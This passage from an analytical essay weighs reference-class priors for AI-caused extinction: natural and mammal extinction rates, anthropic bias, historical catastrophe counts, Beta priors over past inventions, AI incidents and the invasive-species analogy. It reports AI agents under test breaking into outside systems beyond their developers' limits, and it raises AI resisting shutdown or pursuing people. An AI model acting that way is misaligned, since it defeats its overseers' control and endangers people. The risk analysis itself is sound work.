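If L is 1 in 10, ln(1/L) is 2.3, and dividing by 200,000 years gives a yearly rate of 1 in 87,000. If L is one in a million, ln(1/L) is 13.8 and the rate is 1 in 14,000. The authors conclude that the yearly risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting from an earlier date lowers both limits.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Probably below | Almost certainly below |
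|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, from a fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Applying the two-million-year record in the bottom row to *Homo sapiens* requires the extra assumption that our ancestors were a single population that faced the same risk throughout. A genus normally outlives any one of its species, because it dies out only when all of them do, and most species of *Homo* are gone. The assumption may be acceptable, but the 200,000-year record is safer to quote.

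### Whether survivors could have seen anything else

A species that dies out early can't study its own history, so perhaps the people doing this calculation were bound to find a long record of survival. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raised this worry about events that destroy whole planets. They argued that Earth's long survival gives a false sense of security, because observers can only live where no such event has happened. They used the ages of planets instead, and still arrived at an upper limit of one such catastrophe per billion years.

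Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested whether the same effect could invalidate their own limits. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further stage, such as acquiring language or science, before anyone could study the species' history. They then recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate, given that humans had survived long enough to pass that stage. The result depends on how long the stage takes, and they tried four models of that duration.

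In the simplest model, humans have the same small chance of passing the stage every year, as they might if language depended on a lucky mutation. The worst case is a chance close to zero, for which the likelihood becomes (1 + μt)e^(−μt). This loosens the limits surprisingly little, from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000 and from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. Suppose, for example, that extinction typically comes after a thousand years and passing the stage typically takes a million. Nearly every such species dies out first, and the few that pass the stage do so after about a thousand years on average. Humanity's 200,000-year history would therefore be very unlikely at that extinction rate, even among species that pass the stage.

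Of two other models, one lets the yearly chance rise over time, as it might in a growing population, and the other requires several steps in sequence. With two steps, observers in the same dangerous world would typically have a past of about 2,000 years. The bias grows with the number of steps, because the total waiting time becomes more regular and an early arrival less likely. But the model needs 16 steps to reconcile a risk of 1 in 14,000 with an expected record of about 200,000 years, and it then implies a chance of less than one in a trillion that observers would emerge within 10,000 years.

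The fourth model assumes that the stage takes a fixed time τ, with no luck involved. The likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)), and if τ is the full 200,000 years it equals 1 for every rate, so survival provides no information about the rate. Only this model removes the limits entirely, though the second and third come close at extreme parameter values. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000, humans would have needed the 1-in-500-million luck calculated above (the paper has 1 in 200 million), and someone who accepts luck on that scale should also accept that scientists might have appeared early. Archaeologists have also found artwork and advanced tools in parts of Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so development doesn't seem to have followed a fixed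 timetable.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the correction was unnecessary in the first place. The 2019 authors took it as given that humans survived long enough to become observers, but that survival is itself evidence against high extinction rates. The full evidence is that humans have lasted until now and became observers at some point before now. Its probability, for a given μ, is

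(chance of becoming observers by now, given survival) × e^(−μt).

The first factor doesn't depend on μ, so it cancels when we compare rates. The original limits are therefore unchanged, even in the fixed-time model. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose existence never depended on human survival. The Martian would treat 200,000 years without an extinction as ordinary evidence of a low rate, and a human with the same facts has no good reason to treat it differently.

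Rose (2024), in a forum post also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, reported a more than 80% chance of eventually agreeing with Thomas entirely. Lukas Finnveden replied with a case in which a small effect remains. The case relies on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that a person should reason as if drawn at random from all observers who exist. Suppose the risk per period is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. After surviving one period, ordinary updating lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 35.7%. With two inhabited planets and the self-sampling assumption, it falls only to about 38.5%. Another commenter, Trammell, attributed this difference to a separate puzzle about how many observers there will ever be, and Finnveden found that persuasive.

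An analyst who wants to reject the natural extinction rate as a prior for AI will therefore need a better reason than survivorship bias.

### From a limit to an estimate

Humanity's survival so far puts an upper limit on the natural extinction rate but does little to show which lower rate is most likely. Humans had a 99.8% chance of lasting 200,000 years at a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, and still had an 82% chance at a rate a hundred times higher. Centring a prior on the upper limit can therefore badly distort an estimate. In the running example from the last section, with the prior's width and the estimate's noise both at 1, an analyst shrank a 10% estimate to 0.29% by using the mammal rate. Had she centred her prior on the upper limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, she would have got 2.4%, mostly because she had treated that limit as the most likely rate.

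Estimating μ from survival requires a prior for μ. Thomas makes the same point in cautioning that someone who began by strongly favouring high rates could still end up above the limit. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* uses a simple model in which every level of risk per century, from 0 to 100%, starts out equally likely. The chance of extinction in the nth century, given survival through all the earlier ones, is then 1/(n + 1). After 2,000 centuries, this is about 1 in 2,000 per century, or 1 in 200,000 a year.

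*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) applies the same rule, Laplace's law of succession, to only the last hundred centuries. This gives a natural risk of at most around 1% per century, about twenty times the previous estimate, because it counts a twentieth as many years. The calculation is naive, as the paper says, because the rule gives humanity a 50% chance of dying out in its first century, which is implausible for a species that had just appeared. If we instead give equal weight to each tenfold range of μ between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 per year, then update on 200,000 years of survival, the mean is about 1 in 1.1 million per year.

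That is close to what palaeontologists find in other species, although the agreement is partly luck, since a lower starting range would have produced a lower mean. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected such rates to check their limits. Fossil estimates for mammals include 1.8 extinctions per million species-years at the high end and 0.4 for mammals of the Cenozoic, roughly the last 66 million years. A method based on reconstructed family trees, which other researchers have criticized, gives only 0.023. All of these are below the 200,000-year limits, as they should be if the limits are sound. The highest is above the probable limit from two million years of *Homo*, which is another reason to be careful with that row. Over the 74 years to 2100, the highest rate gives a 0.013% chance of extinction and the lowest 0.00017%, so estimates of the mammal rate differ by a factor of almost eighty.

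Hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, are a closer comparison. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median span for hominin species is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, which again implies a yearly extinction rate of very roughly 1 in a million. Humans today have a wider range, a larger population and a more varied diet than most mammals, which should lower their risk. Our lineage probably drove some hominin species extinct, so those extinctions aren't purely natural in the sense the 2019 paper requires.

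The authors also compared their limits with the frequency of individual disasters. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every six million years, and even a generous count of mass extinctions gives 18 in 541 million years. Large volcanic eruptions are more frequent than the limit of 1 in 87,000, at one every 17,000 years by one estimate, but they evidently don't kill everyone. Human communities in South Africa thrived through the most severe eruption of the last two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

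### Counting deaths short of extinction

Some disasters have killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest alive, so researchers can count actual cases. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, did so in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He took Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He found 17 events that had killed at least 1% of humanity in less than ten years: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics.

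Eleven of the 17 disasters happened after 1500, a rate of about 0.02 a year. Larger disasters were rarer roughly in proportion to their size, so Steinhardt models the frequency of an event that kills a share r of humanity as proportional to 1/r. By this rule, the rate for disasters that kill 10% of humanity is 0.002 a year, or one every five centuries. If that rate holds, the chance of at least one by the end of 2100 is about 14%.

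These rates are less reliable than they look. Recorded disasters become much more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. This is true even of famines, which better farming should have reduced, so chroniclers probably missed many earlier disasters. Since about 1960 the world has been unusually calm. Using a lower threshold of 0.1% of humanity, Steinhardt counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, and one of each in the second half. He expects the improvement in food production to last but is much less sure about the peace. Someone who believes both will last should use a rate below 0.02, though badly incomplete old records would be a reason to use a higher one.

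Even so, this record is a much better starting point for questions about mass death than about extinction. An analyst can use eleven cases of mass death to estimate a frequency and argue about its error, but with no cases of extinction she can only put an upper limit on the frequency.

Extending the 1/r rule to r = 100% would not get her around this, because the rule must break down somewhere between the death of a tenth of humanity and the death of everyone. As people die, for example, an epidemic has fewer hosts to spread through, and fewer people need food during a famine. The extended rule would give a yearly extinction risk of 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, the chance of humans surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−40), about four in a billion billion. Conditions after 1500 differ from those of the Stone Age, but not in a way that makes such a rate plausible.

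Evidence from that gap is scarce and disputed. Steinhardt lists the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago as an important prehistoric event, with a 97% drop in the human population that was possibly due to the volcano. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call that theory controversial and point out that most of our great-ape relatives show no population collapse from the same period.

Steinhardt's rates also cover all causes together. A forecaster who wants the chance that some disaster will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 could reasonably start near 14%, but the record contains no cases of AI causing such a disaster. Steinhardt takes the 5% that his rate gives for the next 25 years and adds 10 percentage points for AI. He argues that AI systems can copy themselves, as pathogens do, and could learn to coordinate in large groups, as armies do. The additional 10 points are an argument-based estimate like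 Carlsmith's, and the historical record does little to check them.

### Grilo's prior for AI

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the natural rate directly to AI. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he announced a bet that humanity would survive to the end of 2027. Colbourn had said that AGI was zero to five years away and was about 90% likely to bring doom.

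Colbourn asked Grilo how he could be so confident. Grilo answered that mammal species usually last about a million years, so he starts from an extinction risk of 10⁻⁶ a year. He had seen no convincing argument for a much higher risk, and would want a detailed quantitative model. He guessed that the risk was about 10⁻⁷ a year, a tenth of his starting figure, because humans currently have tight control of AI development. If that risk stayed constant, it would total 0.00074% over 74 years.

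Colbourn replied that the lifespan of mammal species was hardly relevant, because significant technology had been absent for 99.99% of the last million years. He thought the hominins and other species that *Homo sapiens* wiped out might be a better comparison. Grilo pointed to Freitas-Groff's survey of priors and said it was unclear to him whether extinction risk had risen in the last hundred years. (He also estimates an astronomically low risk from war, in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*.)

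The survival formula can be used to test Colbourn's objection. His 99.99% leaves a hundred years of significant technology. With t = 100, the formula gives a probable upper limit of 2.3% a year, which would allow an 82% chance of extinction by 2100. So if technology changed the risk, our survival of the technological period so far puts almost no useful limit on it.

For advanced AI the limit disappears completely. Write the total risk as a natural rate μ_N, which has applied for all t years of human history, plus an AI rate μ_A, which applies only for the t_A years in which dangerous AI systems have existed. The likelihood of surviving until now is then

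e^(−μ_N·t) × e^(−μ_A·t_A).

If the danger begins only with systems more capable than any yet built, t_A is zero and the second factor is 1 for every value of μ_A. Human survival so far is then equally probable whether AI will be lethal or harmless. The first factor provides no information about μ_A, however many thousands of years it covers.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, and they write that they can offer "no similar guarantee" for risks that our ancestors did not face. They give nuclear war as an example. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the limit of 1 in 14,000. They also write that the existential risks of nuclear weapons and climate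 change might have seemed extremely implausible a century ago, and they name artificial general intelligence among the technologies that people should be cautious about dismissing.

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, disputes even the claim that natural risks haven't risen. He argues that natural hazards may be significantly more dangerous than the argument from deep history suggests, because they now strike a civilization with weaknesses that Stone Age foragers didn't share. His concern extends to the collapse of civilization, a less extreme outcome than extinction. The 2019 paper acknowledges part of this, mentioning that a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and that modern travel could spread a disease that once would have stayed local.

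Researchers draw different lessons from the low natural extinction rate. Grilo starts from it and concludes that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone. Critch and Krueger use it to conclude that if humanity dies out this century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause, and then devote their report to AI. The conclusions don't strictly contradict each other, since one concerns the likelihood of extinction and the other its cause, but only Grilo's argument requires the natural rate to apply to AI.

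### The best case for the mammal rate

The record of other mammals supports Grilo's starting point better than human survival does, and the likelihood calculation above doesn't weaken that support. His 10⁻⁶ comes from this record, and many of the mammals in it faced dangers that were new to them, such as predators from other continents, changing climates and unfamiliar diseases. An average over millions of species-years already includes the extinctions those dangers caused, so the novelty of AI isn't enough to put humanity outside the reference class. The average may even be too high because, as Steinhardt notes, some species in the fossil record disappear by evolving into others.

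No other candidate prior has data on this scale. It also lets us express vague alarm as a multiple of the natural extinction rate. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 is claiming an average risk of about 0.14% a year, some 1,400 times the mammal rate. She should be able to say what makes this century so much more dangerous than a typical one for a mammal. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a similar point about the claim that a natural disease has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. Anyone who claims this has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk from disease by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest limit. Asking for the multiplier would improve the discussion of many proposed dangers a good deal.

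An average extinction rate doesn't show how the risk is distributed over time. Suppose a mammal species is safe in 9,999 centuries out of 10,000 and always dies out in the remaining one. Its average extinction risk is still 10⁻⁶ a year. That average is useful to someone who can't tell which kind of century she is in, but much less useful once she has evidence about it. Similarly, the average forty-year-old is very unlikely to die this year, but that average is a poor estimate of the risk for a forty-year-old who has just been shot.

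Grilo and Colbourn disagree about whether the arrival of advanced AI resembles the wound. The mammal data can't settle this, but they do suggest that risk is uneven, since Steinhardt's figures show mammals dying out at many times their usual rate while humans were spreading across the world. Starting from 10⁻⁶, as Grilo does, is consistent with reaching a much higher estimate if the evidence about AI has a large enough likelihood ratio.

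Grilo's own adjustment goes the other way, and this is the weakest part of his reasoning. He discounts the rate at which mammals go extinct to account for human control of AI. Such a discount makes sense for the risk from uncontrolled AI, but past mammal extinctions didn't depend on control of AI. His reason is also about current control, so it gives little support to using the same rate in 2060.

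He breaks his estimate into two probabilities. He puts a 0.1% chance on gross world product growing by at least 30% in a single year by 2027, which he treats as a sign of transformative AI, and a 0.01% chance on extinction if that happens. These multiply to 10⁻⁷, but he says he chose them to be consistent with the 10⁻⁷ he already had, so they can't count as separate support for it. The second probability lowers the product more, and it concerns what happens after AI has transformed the economy, a situation no mammal has been in.

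In another discussion, Grilo gave 10⁻⁷ as the risk for a whole decade, a tenth as much per year. He said he would adopt a much higher estimate if AI caused a catastrophe that killed a million people in a year, or if someone produced a quantitative model with empirical inputs that gave a high result. The first condition is reasonable if smaller disasters would come before a fatal one, as Carlsmith also expects, but it would be a poor test for someone who thinks a capable system would avoid causing small disasters.

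If the analyst in the running example centres her prior on Grilo's 0.00074% by 2100, her 10% estimate shrinks to 0.091% with a prior width of 1 and to 1.6% with a width of 2. She can't use the spread among mammal species to choose the width, because it measures how much natural extinction rates vary among mammals, not how far the risk from AI could be from all those rates.

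## The record of past technologies

One reason to doubt that the extinction rate of mammals has much bearing on AI is that mammals don't invent technologies. People have invented many, including quite a few that a sensible observer at the time might have expected to end the world, and none has. Freitas-Groff thinks past technologies may be the most obvious reference class for superhuman AI, and the 4% prior in the running example came from this class. But the record contains no extinctions, so any probability derived from it depends mostly on an assumption the analyst has to make.

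### From zero extinctions to a probability

Suppose every threatening invention has the same unknown chance p of killing everyone, and humanity has survived n of them. Dividing extinctions by inventions gives an estimate of zero for p, whether n is three or three thousand, but surviving three inventions doesn't justify certainty that the next one is safe. Statisticians usually avoid this problem by starting with a distribution over p and updating it on the record.

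The Beta distribution makes the updating easy. Its density at p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1),

and its mean is a/(a + b). The numbers a and b work like counts of extinctions and survivals that the analyst pretends to have seen beforehand. The probability of surviving n inventions is (1 − p)ⁿ, and multiplying the density by this gives

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − 1).

The posterior is another Beta distribution, with b + n in place of b. Its mean, a/(a + b + n), is the probability that the next threatening invention kills everyone.

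Two starting distributions are popular. With a = b = 1, every value of p is equally likely and the result is 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule again. With a = b = 0.5, often called the Jeffreys prior, values of p near 0 and 1 are more likely than those in between, and the result is 0.5/(n + 1).

| Inventions survived | Starting from Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Starting from a uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|
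| 7 | 6.3% | 11% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% |

The uniform distribution gives roughly twice the estimate that Beta(0.5, 0.5) does, and the gap would be much smaller if there had been some extinctions to count. For example, no events in 20 trials give 4.5% from the uniform distribution and 2.4% from Beta(0.5, 0.5), while three events in 20 trials give 18% and 17%. Freitas-Groff also uses the method to estimate how often a major invention transforms the world, and he notes that the starting distribution matters less there because some inventions have transformed it.

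The calculation also gives a width, which the mammal data couldn't. In base-10 log-odds, the updated distribution has a standard deviation of almost 1 if the analyst started from Beta(0.5, 0.5), and a little under 0.6 if she started from the uniform distribution. Increasing the number of inventions survived from 7 to 81 lowers the centre but barely changes these widths, which depend mainly on the starting distribution.

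### What counts as one invention

Freitas-Groff used Beta(0.5, 0.5) with three counts of past technologies. For the first, he picked every invention in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions for which he could construct a story about an extinction-like catastrophe. He reports a probability of 0.61%, which corresponds to 81 inventions. He then grouped these into fairly distinct categories, which gives 5.0% and corresponds to 9 categories. For the third count, he used the share of today's emerging technologies that have plausible claims of extinction risk to estimate how many past technologies would have looked that dangerous to him. That gives 6.33%, which corresponds to about 6.9 technologies.

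His weighted average of the three is 3.94%. If the analyst in the running example uses the lowest figure as her centre, with the prior's width and the noise both at 1, her 10% estimate shrinks to 2.5%. With the highest it shrinks to 8.0%. (All of these priors assume that someone builds the AI, so her 10% should assume it too.)

None of the counts is clearly wrong. Someone who sees AI as one more invention on a long list will prefer the count of 81, while someone who thinks it's as big a departure as nuclear weapons will want to compare it with whole categories of technology. As Freitas-Groff admits, whether an invention would have seemed threatening is subjective, and it's harder to judge now that we know how each one turned out.

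He also calculates the extinction rate per item at which humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving a whole list of n items, which is 1 − 0.01^(1/n). This rate is 5.5% for the 81 inventions, 40% for the 9 categories and 49% for the shortest count. He calls these figures 99th percentiles, but they are upper limits inferred from survival, like those for natural extinction in the previous section (the 99th percentile of his updated distribution for 81 inventions is about 4%). The limits show that a short list can rule out only very high extinction rates.

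### Starting below one half

Both starting distributions give the first threatening invention a 50% chance of killing everyone. The uniform distribution implies that humanity had a 1.2% chance of surviving 81 such inventions, and Beta(0.5, 0.5) implies about 6%. Few people would endorse either figure. Freitas-Groff expects his results to be too high for this reason and suggests treating them as a rough upper bound.

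Tom Davidson faced the same problem in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) with the arrival of AGI, another event that has never happened. He asked how likely researchers were to build AGI by 2036, given only that they had been trying since 1956 without success. With a uniform starting distribution and one trial per year, 64 failures give a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance in the sixteen years to 2036. But the same distribution gives the field a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within ten. The 91% also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. It becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

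His remedy is to choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success on the first attempt, from evidence. If that probability is 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1/(N + n/v).

The quantity v is the number of "virtual successes", and a smaller v makes each failure count for more. Setting N to 2 gives both earlier formulas, with v = 1 for the uniform distribution and v = 0.5 for Beta(0.5, 0.5).

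To choose N, Davidson looks at several reference classes. A notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Technologies that transform work and society have been rare enough to suggest an upper limit of 1 in 130. He gives most weight to scientific fields that openly pursue an ambitious but feasible technology. He lists 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years, and adjusts somewhat for having left out failures. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and settles on 1 in 300, with a preferred range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

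With yearly trials, 1 in 300 gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, and the ends of the range give 1.5% and 8.9%. The definition of a trial matters almost as much. If each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers is a trial, his central estimate rises to 8%. If trials are increases in the computing power used to develop the largest systems, it rises to about 15%. Both inputs were growing quickly, so many trials would occur before 2036. Halving v from 1 to 0.5 lowers the original 4.2% only to 3.6%. His overall estimate was 8%, and other defensible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%. The forecast dates from 2021 and is out of date, but it still demonstrates the method well.

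Davidson concludes that decades of failure are a good reason to doubt that success is imminent, but can't by themselves justify a very low probability. Anyone with a very low probability must have started with a low first-trial probability, and the same is true for extinction. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000 and v = 1, the probability that the next invention causes extinction is 0.099% after surviving 7 inventions and 0.093% after surviving 81. A prior that low therefore comes almost entirely from the first-trial probability, rather than from the history of technology.

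### Carrying the method over to extinction

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a guide to Davidson's report, argues that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability, so a prior built on it is useless. The objection has some merit for inventions, since it's unclear whether the first threatening one was gunpowder or fire.

An analyst can avoid identifying the first trial by considering the whole series. She imagines herself before any of the inventions and estimates the probability that at least one will kill everyone. With v = 1, that probability is n/(N − 1 + n), so her estimate determines N. She then updates on the fact that none of them did.

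| Chance, judged beforehand, that at least one would kill everyone | Prior if AI is one of 81 inventions | Prior if AI is one of 9 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.012% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.61% | 5.3% |

The bottom row nearly matches Freitas-Groff's 0.61% and 5.0%, so his figures suit someone who would have given extinction a 50% chance. A 10% chance seems easier to defend, though someone who had just watched the first hydrogen bomb test might disagree.

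The two columns still differ by a factor of nine. Davidson could make his forecasts almost independent of trial length, because shorter trials are each less likely to succeed but more of them fit into the years before 2036. AI is a single trial on either list, so a larger number of trials can't offset a lower chance per trial, and the analyst still has to decide how large a technology AI is.

Using years as trials doesn't solve her problem. The nuclear age has lasted about 81 years, so a uniform starting distribution gives a 1.2% chance of extinction in the next year, the same as for the next invention after 81 safe ones. But yearly risk accumulates, and the chance of extinction over the next 74 years is 47%, even though the estimate falls after each safe year. She can avoid this result by choosing a much lower first-trial probability for a year than for an invention, as Davidson's method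 requires.

### What a count of extinctions leaves out

No historian could record a human extinction caused by technology, so the count of such extinctions was bound to be zero. The same survivorship worry applied to the fossil record, and Thomas's answer, that survival is still evidence against high risks, applies equally well to inventions. But the evidence is rather weak when the list of inventions is short. If each invention had a 10% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had a 48% chance of surviving 7 of them, but only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of surviving 81.

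A better objection is that most inventions could never have killed everyone. Suppose only three of the 81 could have. For an invention known to be of that kind, the relevant record is three survivals, and a Beta(0.5, 0.5) starting distribution gives an estimate of 12.5%. For an invention picked at random from the list, the analyst multiplies this by the 3 in 81 chance that it is one of the dangerous ones and gets 0.46%, not far from the original 0.61%. Including the harmless inventions therefore makes little difference if the analyst has no idea which kind AI is. But if she already has good reason to think that AI could kill everyone, only the three dangerous inventions are relevant, and her estimate comes mostly from the starting distribution.

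The dangerous inventions are also likely to be recent ones. Freitas-Groff's ten-year figures correspond to 91 inventions in 10 categories, compared with 81 in 9 for fifty years, presumably because the longer calculation leaves out inventions less than fifty years old. Nuclear weapons have passed the fifty-year mark and count as a success, but they are still dangerous.

Counting only extinctions also ignores information from less severe events. The year of the Cuban Missile Crisis counts the same as a quiet year. An analyst can recover some of this information by splitting the probability of extinction into parts, such as the chance of a nuclear war and the chance that such a war kills everyone. Near misses help estimate the first, and the death tolls of smaller disasters help a little with the second.

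Freitas-Groff's figures for biological terrorism are an example of this. Attacks happen about once a year, and extrapolating from their death tolls with a power law gives a 0.0011% chance that any one attack kills eight billion people. Over fifty years that comes to 0.056%, about a tenth of the lowest figure from his counts of inventions. Using data on smaller disasters makes the estimate much lower here, provided that the same power law holds from the attacks on record up to the death of everyone, which nobody can check.

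Near misses are harder to interpret. A long series of them without a disaster could mean that people have been lucky, which should raise the estimate, or that the last safeguard is reliable, which should lower it. Telling these apart requires detailed knowledge of each case, and an analyst who relies on that knowledge is close to making the kind of argument-based estimate that the prior was meant to check.

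### Product defects and other alleged threats

Freitas-Groff offers three more classes that bear on technology. These are his results for fifty years, with the inventions for comparison.

| Class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Product defects | 0.000000021% | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Damage from AI systems to date | 0 | 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
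| Other alleged extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

The case for basing the prior on product defects is that AI is a product and good data exist on how often products go wrong. But the rate depends almost entirely on what counts as going wrong. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years, and 8.2% for a defect that could kill someone. By one rough guess, the chance that a defect kills a given car's owner is about 1 in 27 million. The lowest figure in the table is the chance of dying from recalled meat.

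He ranks this class near the bottom for usefulness, because it's unclear which defect would correspond to catastrophe and because cars and drugs are so unlike a misaligned AI. Recall rates also depend on how much a society cares about safety, and the share of cars with reported defects rose as cars became safer. A recall works only if the owner can take the car back to the garage. If an AI system could resist being switched off, its makers might not be able to recall it.

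AI can be compared with other alleged threats to humanity, including asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks, nuclear war, climate change, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Freitas-Groff argues that this comparison is natural if the only basis for thinking AI dangerous is a compelling argument, since people have also argued that these other threats could kill everyone. Killing every human is difficult whatever the cause, which should lower the estimate for AI too.

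However, he thinks an AI with goals could be much more dangerous than an accident, because something that deliberately pursues people is more likely to reach everyone. He therefore expects the class to give too low a prior. He acknowledges that the prior might instead be too high, because scientists have examined these threats more thoroughly than AI and shown that some could cause extinction.

Some of the figures, including 1 in 1,000,000 a year each for synthetic biology and nanotechnology, are for an "infinite impact", which covers extinction and also a collapse of civilization from which people never recover. The class is also limited to threats for which someone has made an estimate with some empirical basis. AI would not qualify, and there's no obvious reason why the risks that are easiest to calculate should be typical of the others.

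### AI systems to date

The damage done by existing AI systems would be a convenient source for the prior. Freitas-Groff tried using cases from 1982 onwards in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. He found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and probably fewer than ten. He fitted several curves to the death tolls and extended them to eight billion deaths.

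The normal and lognormal curves gave a yearly probability of effectively zero. The Pareto curve, which has a much heavier tail, gave between 0.002% and 0.01%, depending on which harms he included. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. The summary figures also contain an error, since the highest value in the table is lower than the geometric mean. That value appears to be the ten-year maximum, and the fifty-year maximum should be about 0.5%. He considers this class natural in principle but uninformative about extinction, and that seems right.

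The data also bear on what counts as a trial. About 11% of the major AI companies had been involved in a "critical" incident, one that killed or nearly killed many people or seriously disrupted a country's interests. If each company independently had that chance of a critical incident, the chance of at least one among them would be 65%. If every deployed system adds some risk of its own, thousands of advanced systems are more dangerous than one, and treating "AI" as a single invention hides this.

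The class has changed since he wrote in 2023. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into the computer systems of outside organizations. Neither company has reported any deaths, so these cases would add only zeros to the death tolls. But they weaken the assumption that one curve can describe AI incidents from 1982 to the present, because for most of that time no system could do this.

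The incidents are more useful as evidence about one stage of the argument for catastrophe, because they show that capable systems can act outside the limits their developers meant to set, even during tests. They don't show that a system could keep control of what it reached, let alone kill everyone. They also don't give a rate, since the number of disclosures depends on how many tests the companies run, how they design those tests and how much they publish.

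An analyst could instead update the prior by assigning the incidents a likelihood ratio. They seem more probable if advanced AI will be hard to control than if it will be easy, but they would also be fairly common if developers find such failures early and fix them. A ratio of 3 would raise a prior of 0.61% to 1.8%, and a ratio of 100 would be hard to defend. If she has already used the incidents to raise her argument-based estimate, she should leave them out of the prior.

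## Extinctions caused by a more capable species

Advanced AI, unlike past inventions, might make its own plans. People who think this difference is decisive often compare AI with a newly arrived species. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would likewise depend on machines that surpassed it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that AIs could become "like an invasive species", and notes that humans helped drive woolly mammoths and Neanderthals to extinction.

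If AI belongs in this class, the base rate is how often the arrival of a more capable species wipes out the species already there. Like the priors from past inventions, this one is conditional on someone building the AI. Freitas-Groff gives the class more weight than any other in his survey. It is also the only one for which he has no strong view on whether the figures are too high or too low.

### Dividing by eight, or by 450

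He starts with megafauna, which palaeontologists usually define as animals weighing at least 45 kg. About half of all megafauna species died out after humans arrived. Other animals are also intelligent, but he knows of no other species that has caused widespread extinctions. He therefore also divides this share by the number of living great ape species (eight, including humans) and by the number of primate species (about 450). He does the same with genera (four of great apes and 72 of primates).

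| What died out, or may die out | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.076% |
| All mammal species, projected for the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.035% |

Across the first row, the prior falls by a factor of 450 while the facts about megafauna stay the same. If the analyst in the running example keeps the prior's width and the noise at 1, her 10% estimate becomes 25% when she centres the prior on the first figure, 7.9% when she centres it on the second, and 1.1% when she centres it on the third.

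Dividing by eight averages one species that wiped out half the megafauna with seven that wiped out none. This amounts to giving AI a one-in-eight chance of having the impact of humans and a seven-in-eight chance of having the impact of gorillas. Dividing by 450 lowers the first chance to 1 in 450, which is hard to defend because the question already assumes AI that surpasses people, and such a system isn't a random draw from a list of species that includes lemurs. Using the undivided 50% errs in the other direction, because it assumes that anything as capable as humans would also treat its neighbours as humans did.

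The prior would be clearer written as q × 50%, where q is the probability that AI would displace other species as humans did. The analyst can then argue directly about q, which she can't determine by counting apes.

Freitas-Groff also includes invasive mammals, which bring new abilities to an ecosystem but aren't necessarily cleverer than the animals already there. In data on island birds, each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores didn't raise it at all. An advantage of these cases is that they involve many different invading species.

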